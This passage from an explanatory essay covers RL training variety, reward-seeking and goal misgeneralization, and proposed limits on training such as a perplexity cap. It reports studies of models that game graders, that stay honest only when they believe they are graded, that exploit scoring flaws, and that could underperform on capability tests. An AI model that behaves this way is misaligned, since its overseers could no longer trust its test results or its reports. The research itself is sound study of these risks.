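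Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of one RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. They compared the grader with the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. On three features of coding style, the gap between the grader and these other authorities tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. When the researchers compared the other authorities with each other, the gaps stayed small and changed less. RL therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

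The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, while the early version's changed little with those beliefs. A model like the late version could pass an honesty test because it infers that the test rewards honesty, then behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading.

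In a simpler demonstration, one late version of the model answered 4 when the researchers asked it for a random odd number. The prompt contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewards even numbers.

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues tested models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to exploit flaws in its scoring. That version's average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5, another model, that had learned to exploit flaws less thoroughly showed a much smaller change. Exploiting flaws isn't the same as reward-seeking, since a model can learn to skip every difficult software test without thinking about reward, but the two probably often occur together.

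Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic sampled RL episodes from its model Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of them. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model changes its behaviour to please the grader.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers. Using the same kind of contrasting documents, vigji did not find the increase that Højmark and colleagues had seen in o3.

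RL therefore doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking, or at least not by an amount this method can detect. The two models differ in their earlier training, abilities, and the length and content of their RL, and any of these could matter. A weaker model may be worse at working out what a grader rewards, which would remove much of the advantage reward-seeking needs to spread.

Neither study deliberately varied the number of environments. The later versions of o3 had done more RL than the earlier ones and were probably also more capable, so the rising gap can't be attributed to variety. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test. Researchers would pick environments in which thinking about reward gives a known advantage and train a model to think about reward in a chosen share of attempts. They would then run RL on different numbers of these environments and see whether reward-seeking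 becomes dominant from a lower starting share when there are more of them.

### When too little variety teaches the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The best-known example is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in CoinRun, the platform game in which Cobbe and colleagues counted how many levels an agent needs. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Højmark and colleagues cite the experiment as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

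More levels of the same kind, however many, could not have prevented this, because the platforms and obstacles would vary but the coin would still be on the far right. Cobbe and colleagues' best agents solved 98% of new levels, but the coin was on the far right in those levels too, so the agents could have been pursuing either the coin or the right-hand end.

A small amount of the right variety had a large effect on the agents' goals. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just a few of every hundred training levels, agents ran past it much less often.

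A second toy model helps to explain how such a small share can matter. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, training changes the score behind each strategy $i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(R_i-\overline{R}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the system uses the strategy, $R_i$ is the strategy's reward, and $\overline{R}$ is the current average. Geodesic is a research group that studies how a model's state before RL affects what RL does to it.

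Suppose a system acts on a good motive in 2% of its attempts and on a bad one in 1%. Both earn full reward, and all other attempts fail. Training reinforces the good motive twice as strongly because it occurs twice as often, so its lead keeps growing. If the shares were reversed, the bad motive would come to dominate instead. A developer who looked only at the rewards would see the same learning curve either way, and the difference would appear only outside training.

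When running right and seeking the coin both always succeed, they earn the same reward, so whichever strategy the network finds first or learns more easily gains an advantage. If the coin is not at the right-hand end in 2% of levels, running right earns up to 2% less than seeking the coin. This difference is small, but it always favours seeking the coin, and its effect can build up over many training steps.

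Geodesic also considers two strategies with unequal rewards: an honest one that solves 80% of tasks, and a trick that always gets full reward without doing the task. If the trick is rare enough at first, the model learns the honest strategy, but further training eventually moves it to the trick because the trick earns more. With small random samples, the model may also find the trick early by chance and keep it. If the scoring favours the wrong behaviour, a good starting point can therefore delay that behaviour without preventing it.

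Geodesic's model contains only one task, so it doesn't cover variety. Its logic suggests, though, that adding environments helps only if pursuing the intended goal then earns a different reward from pursuing its rivals. Moving the coin away from the right-hand end distinguishes a system that pursues the coin from one that heads for the right-hand end, but not from one that pursues whatever the grader rewards, since that system also goes to the coin wherever it is.

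Variety in training can correct one wrong goal and still favour another. Each new environment may expose a crude substitute for the intended goal, such as running right, but a system that seeks reward does well in all of them. It earns the same as a system pursuing the intended goal when every grader is accurate, and more wherever graders make mistakes. Developers who add environments to teach the intended goal would therefore need accurate scoring in them as well as new situations.

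The order of training may also affect which goal a system learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of one or more tasks, then tested them in more than 250 environments outside the training distribution. They found that the features that stand out to an agent strongly influence what it pursues in these new environments.

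Adding variety is a less simple remedy for language models than it was in CoinRun, where levels with a moved coin were mixed with the others during training. Developers usually train language models in stages, so a model may already have a goal before it is trained on the cases that would have corrected it. An early association with a conspicuous feature might survive if later tasks never penalise it. There are also so many possible features that it is hard to know which ones to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's position was the problem because they had designed the experiment that way, but the developer of an office assistant doesn't know in advance which features will cause problems.

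### Whether good behaviour also needs variety

If wrong goals come from gaps in training, developers might have to demonstrate good behaviour in every kind of situation. That would be impractical for a general system. Several groups have therefore tested whether good behaviour carries over from a limited set of examples.

OpenAI trained models with RL on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The situations came from fields including health, science and education. The company then tested the models on more than 50 independent benchmarks of good behaviour. On over 80% of these, the models did better than models given other training with the same amount of computing power. Training on health situations alone also improved behaviour in other fields.

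The health result suggests that good behaviour doesn't need examples from every subject. A model pretrained on varied text already has some general idea of truthfulness before RL, and a doctor's reasons for admitting uncertainty also apply to an engineer. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern for skills, where RL on one subject helped with others that pretraining had covered well. Health is a broad field, however, and may contain many kinds of moral situation, such as conflicts between honesty and comfort, or between a patient's wishes and a risk to others.

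Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models, using their own training data because OpenAI had not published the details of its data. After a short training run of 100 steps with 512 attempts each, GPT-OSS-20B improved in fields left out of its training and on general benchmarks, and it better resisted prompts that asked it to play a harmful character. But the method worked much less well on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data was not good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room for improvement.

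The broad improvement also occurs in models other than OpenAI's, but it depends on the model and probably on the quality of the examples. The replication doesn't show how many different situations are needed, because the researchers varied the models but not the breadth of the data.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that the content of training examples can matter more than their resemblance to the test. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation oneself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

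Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but it did not improve results on separate audits. By Chollet's standard, those models achieved only local generalization. Adding more similar dilemmas would probably have had the same weakness as adding more CoinRun levels with the coin on the right. Examples that explain the reasons for an action may transfer better because the same reasons apply in situations that look very different.

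Anthropic has since had less encouraging results. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability there, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, meaning training in the behaviour and values developers want, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's benchmark results and Lindsey's remark may both be accurate, since a model's average score over 50 tests can rise while it still behaves badly in contexts the tests don't cover.

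Tests are also less informative when a model has learned to look for a grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model and one with the intended values can behave identically while they are being graded. Training the reward-seeking model against bad behaviour may change only its beliefs about what earns reward. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't fully solve this, because a model that can recognise tests would recognise the new ones too.

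Combining the two lines of research would give better evidence. Researchers could train one copy of a model on good behaviour in health alone and another on good behaviour in twenty fields, with equal computing power. They could then give each copy contrasting beliefs about its grader and measure how much its honesty changes. If broader training improved benchmark scores but also made honesty depend more on those beliefs, the extra variety would have taught the model to recognise what graders want more than to value honesty.

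## Whether developers would keep to a limit and whether it could be checked

AI companies now spend heavily on training models in imitations of many kinds of workplace, because they want models that can do many kinds of paid work. A limit on how rich training environments could be would require them to give this up. A company that kept to the limit would also want to know that its rivals were doing the same. It could know this only if an outsider could inspect a training run and tell how rich its environments were.

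### The market for environments

In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on RL environments in the following year. The investor Wing VC estimated far less in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*. It put Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, so even a starting figure of 50 million would reach only 250 million. The true amount is uncertain, because the larger figure describes a plan under discussion and the smaller one is an outsider's guess.

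Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that more than 35 start-ups sell environments. Nearly all have fewer than 20 employees and work for one to three customers. Some copy the look of shopping and delivery websites for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Others imitate office software such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. Doctors, lawyers and accountants write the tasks and the rules for grading them. Kourabi and Patel report that the AI companies want more breadth and variety as well as more tasks, which is the opposite of what a limit would require.

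The cost of computing also encourages developers to spend more on tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times, uses 500,000 tokens per attempt, and costs $15 per million tokens. Computing for one task then costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the company uses the task in five runs. Mechanize argues that spending this much on a badly made task makes little sense. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Redwood Research reached a similar one. Redwood calculated that a billion dollars would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or ten million at $100 each, and $100 is about the price of an hour of a software engineer's time.

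Public figures on how many environments a model trains in are scarce and hard to compare. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first figure counts tasks and the second counts environments, and neither shows how varied the tasks or environments are.

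Language models already help build training tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that started with 450,000 changes programmers had proposed to 30,000 code repositories. A language model reads each repository and writes instructions for installing the software. A program then runs the software's tests before and after the programmer's fix, and keeps the task only if the fix makes every failing test pass without breaking any others. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the proposed changes. Another project, SWE-smith, has a language model put new bugs into working code and keeps those that make at least one test fail, so it doesn't depend on past mistakes.

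In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that models would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves until they could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 24 hours. It guessed that this was about three years away. But models could greatly help human builders well before then. As models take over more of the work, a rule restricting what companies buy from environment vendors would cover less of what their models train on.

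### Whether better environments speed up progress

Some people expected better environments to make AI progress jump. They thought companies had been training on poor environments because good ones were hard to obtain quickly, and that the real gains from RL were still to come. Redwood Research replied that the existing trend already included such improvements. It argued that progress looks steady because many advances add up, though each can seem enormous to the people working on it. Companies had been getting better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, so, on this argument, these had already produced a substantial part of that period's progress. Any extra effort on environments would now be taken from other work that was probably almost as useful.

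Redwood Research counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had massively broken the trend, namely large-scale deep learning and possibly the pretraining of models that generate text. It thought a breakthrough in making environments could be a third, but saw no particular reason to expect one soon.

The strongest evidence for the opposing view is that progress sped up when companies turned to RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training. However, OpenAI was also increasing the computing it used for RL, so these gains don't show how much the environments contributed.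 Redwood Research accepted that RL had probably sped up progress somewhat in 2025.

Models have improved faster than Redwood Research projected. It expected that by about 2028 they would complete half of the well-defined tasks that take a professional a month. METR's measurements from November 2026 put that task length at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months, which would bring it to a working month around the middle of 2027. But better environments can't explain all of this acceleration, because pretraining sped up too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

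People who fear a sudden jump sometimes find Redwood Research's argument reassuring, but it implies that a limit would be harder to keep. If the trend depends on a continuing supply of better environments, a company that stops improving its own will fall behind competitors that only keep up with the trend.

### What an inspector could count

An inspector can estimate the computing power used in training by counting chips, estimating how many operations each performs per second, and checking how long they ran. If a chip does $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is hard to hide. But an inspector couldn't tell from these measurements what the model learned from, because the same chips could run for the same time on mazes or on the whole of the web.

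Richness has no agreed unit. Li and colleagues argue that environment engineering still needs a scientific foundation, including laws that relate environments to the capabilities they produce. Without such laws, an inspector would have to measure some proxy for richness, and a developer could manipulate every obvious proxy.

A cap on the number of environments would depend on where one environment ends and another begins. Kourabi and Patel describe companies combining a chat program, a web browser and a code editor into one realistic software job. The developer could report this as one environment, although an agent has to learn three sets of commands to work in it. Counting tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a developer could stay under a cap with a few hundred very different jobs but exceed it with a million mazes.

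If a limit applied to how far ahead an agent has to plan, a developer could stay under it by cutting a long job into short episodes and saving the state between them. Measures based on how many steps an agent needs, like the planning score for WebShop and ALFWorld, also depend on which agent the inspector uses. A stronger agent fails less often and finishes sooner, which makes the same environment look simpler.

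Tests on unfamiliar tasks address the purpose of a limit more directly, because they measure whether the model has become general. But they can be run only after training, and a developer who wanted a low score could train the model to do badly on anything that resembled the test. Keeping the tests secret would help. The inspector could also train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, but would need access to the weights and a lot of computing power to do so.

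Inspectors would also need a complete list of the environments, which some companies may not have. The Information reports that individual teams or researchers at AI companies often sign their own contracts with data and environment start-ups, though OpenAI has a central team that manages its contracts. Most vendors keep their environments secret and sell them under exclusive contracts. Companies keep environments for later models, so one bought years ago may still be in use.

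### The proposal to cap perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended comparing models by their perplexity after pretraining, which companies already measure, and proposed a limit based on it (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's average loss per piece of text, measured with natural logarithms rather than in bits. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

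OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76.

A cap on perplexity would limit how much a model learns from text, and nobody would have to measure how rich the text is. It would not limit RL environments, because companies measure perplexity before RL begins. Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) named this as one of three drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index.

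| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

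The second drawback is that a company could make its perplexity look worse without making its model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this, but might find it hard to tell whether a subtler change, such as a new way of dividing text into pieces or a different training objective, was legitimate research or an attempt to avoid the cap.

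Kaplan's third objection, the most important for training environments, is that companies barred from improving pretraining would have a reason to put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has some evidence that flawed RL environments contributed to its recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore make RL environments richer, and if varied RL favours reward-seeking, the limit could also affect what models pursue.

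How much progress would continue under a cap? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted the line

$$\text{score}=a+b\,\ell+c\,t,$$

where $t$ is the release date, so $c$ is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap would then at most halve the speed of progress, with a margin of error that runs from 35% to 75% of the normal speed. But these companies were free to improve pretraining too. Under a cap they would move staff and computing power to RL, and progress might slow by less. Ivanov also doubts that the result necessarily applies to the leading closed models.

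Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the cap. Each company now measures loss on its own private code, but they think an outside body could easily build a shared test set. They worry more that researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods during the pause, and that a company that later broke the agreement could apply them all at once. They also think it plausible that RL alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

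Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a capability score after all training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. All three measure the finished model or its effects, so they don't require a definition of richness, but they can't keep a system narrow before it is trained.

### Law and current practice

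The American laws that apply to the largest developers mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will require developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to a million dollars for a first violation. Neither law limits what a model may learn from. A company could put such a limit in its own framework, and California could then enforce it until the company revised the framework.

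Legislators prefer computing power as a measure, and California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. This definition can miss models that advance the frontier. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that did so, used less than that.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed the bill. The ban on traits would apply to the trained system, so a developer would have to predict which environments lead to a forbidden trait or risk discovering it after training.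 The pause would avoid this problem because it would stop advanced development regardless of the training environment.

Companies have sometimes delayed work for safety without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. These short, voluntary delays are weak evidence that companies would accept narrower products for years while rivals did not. Environment vendors would also still have customers elsewhere. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge already sells to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and they report that Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper suppliers.

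OpenAI already trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This restriction limits what a model can reach during training but does not necessarily make its environment less rich. An inspector can check a network connection more easily than the variety of a million tasks, but even this check can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet.
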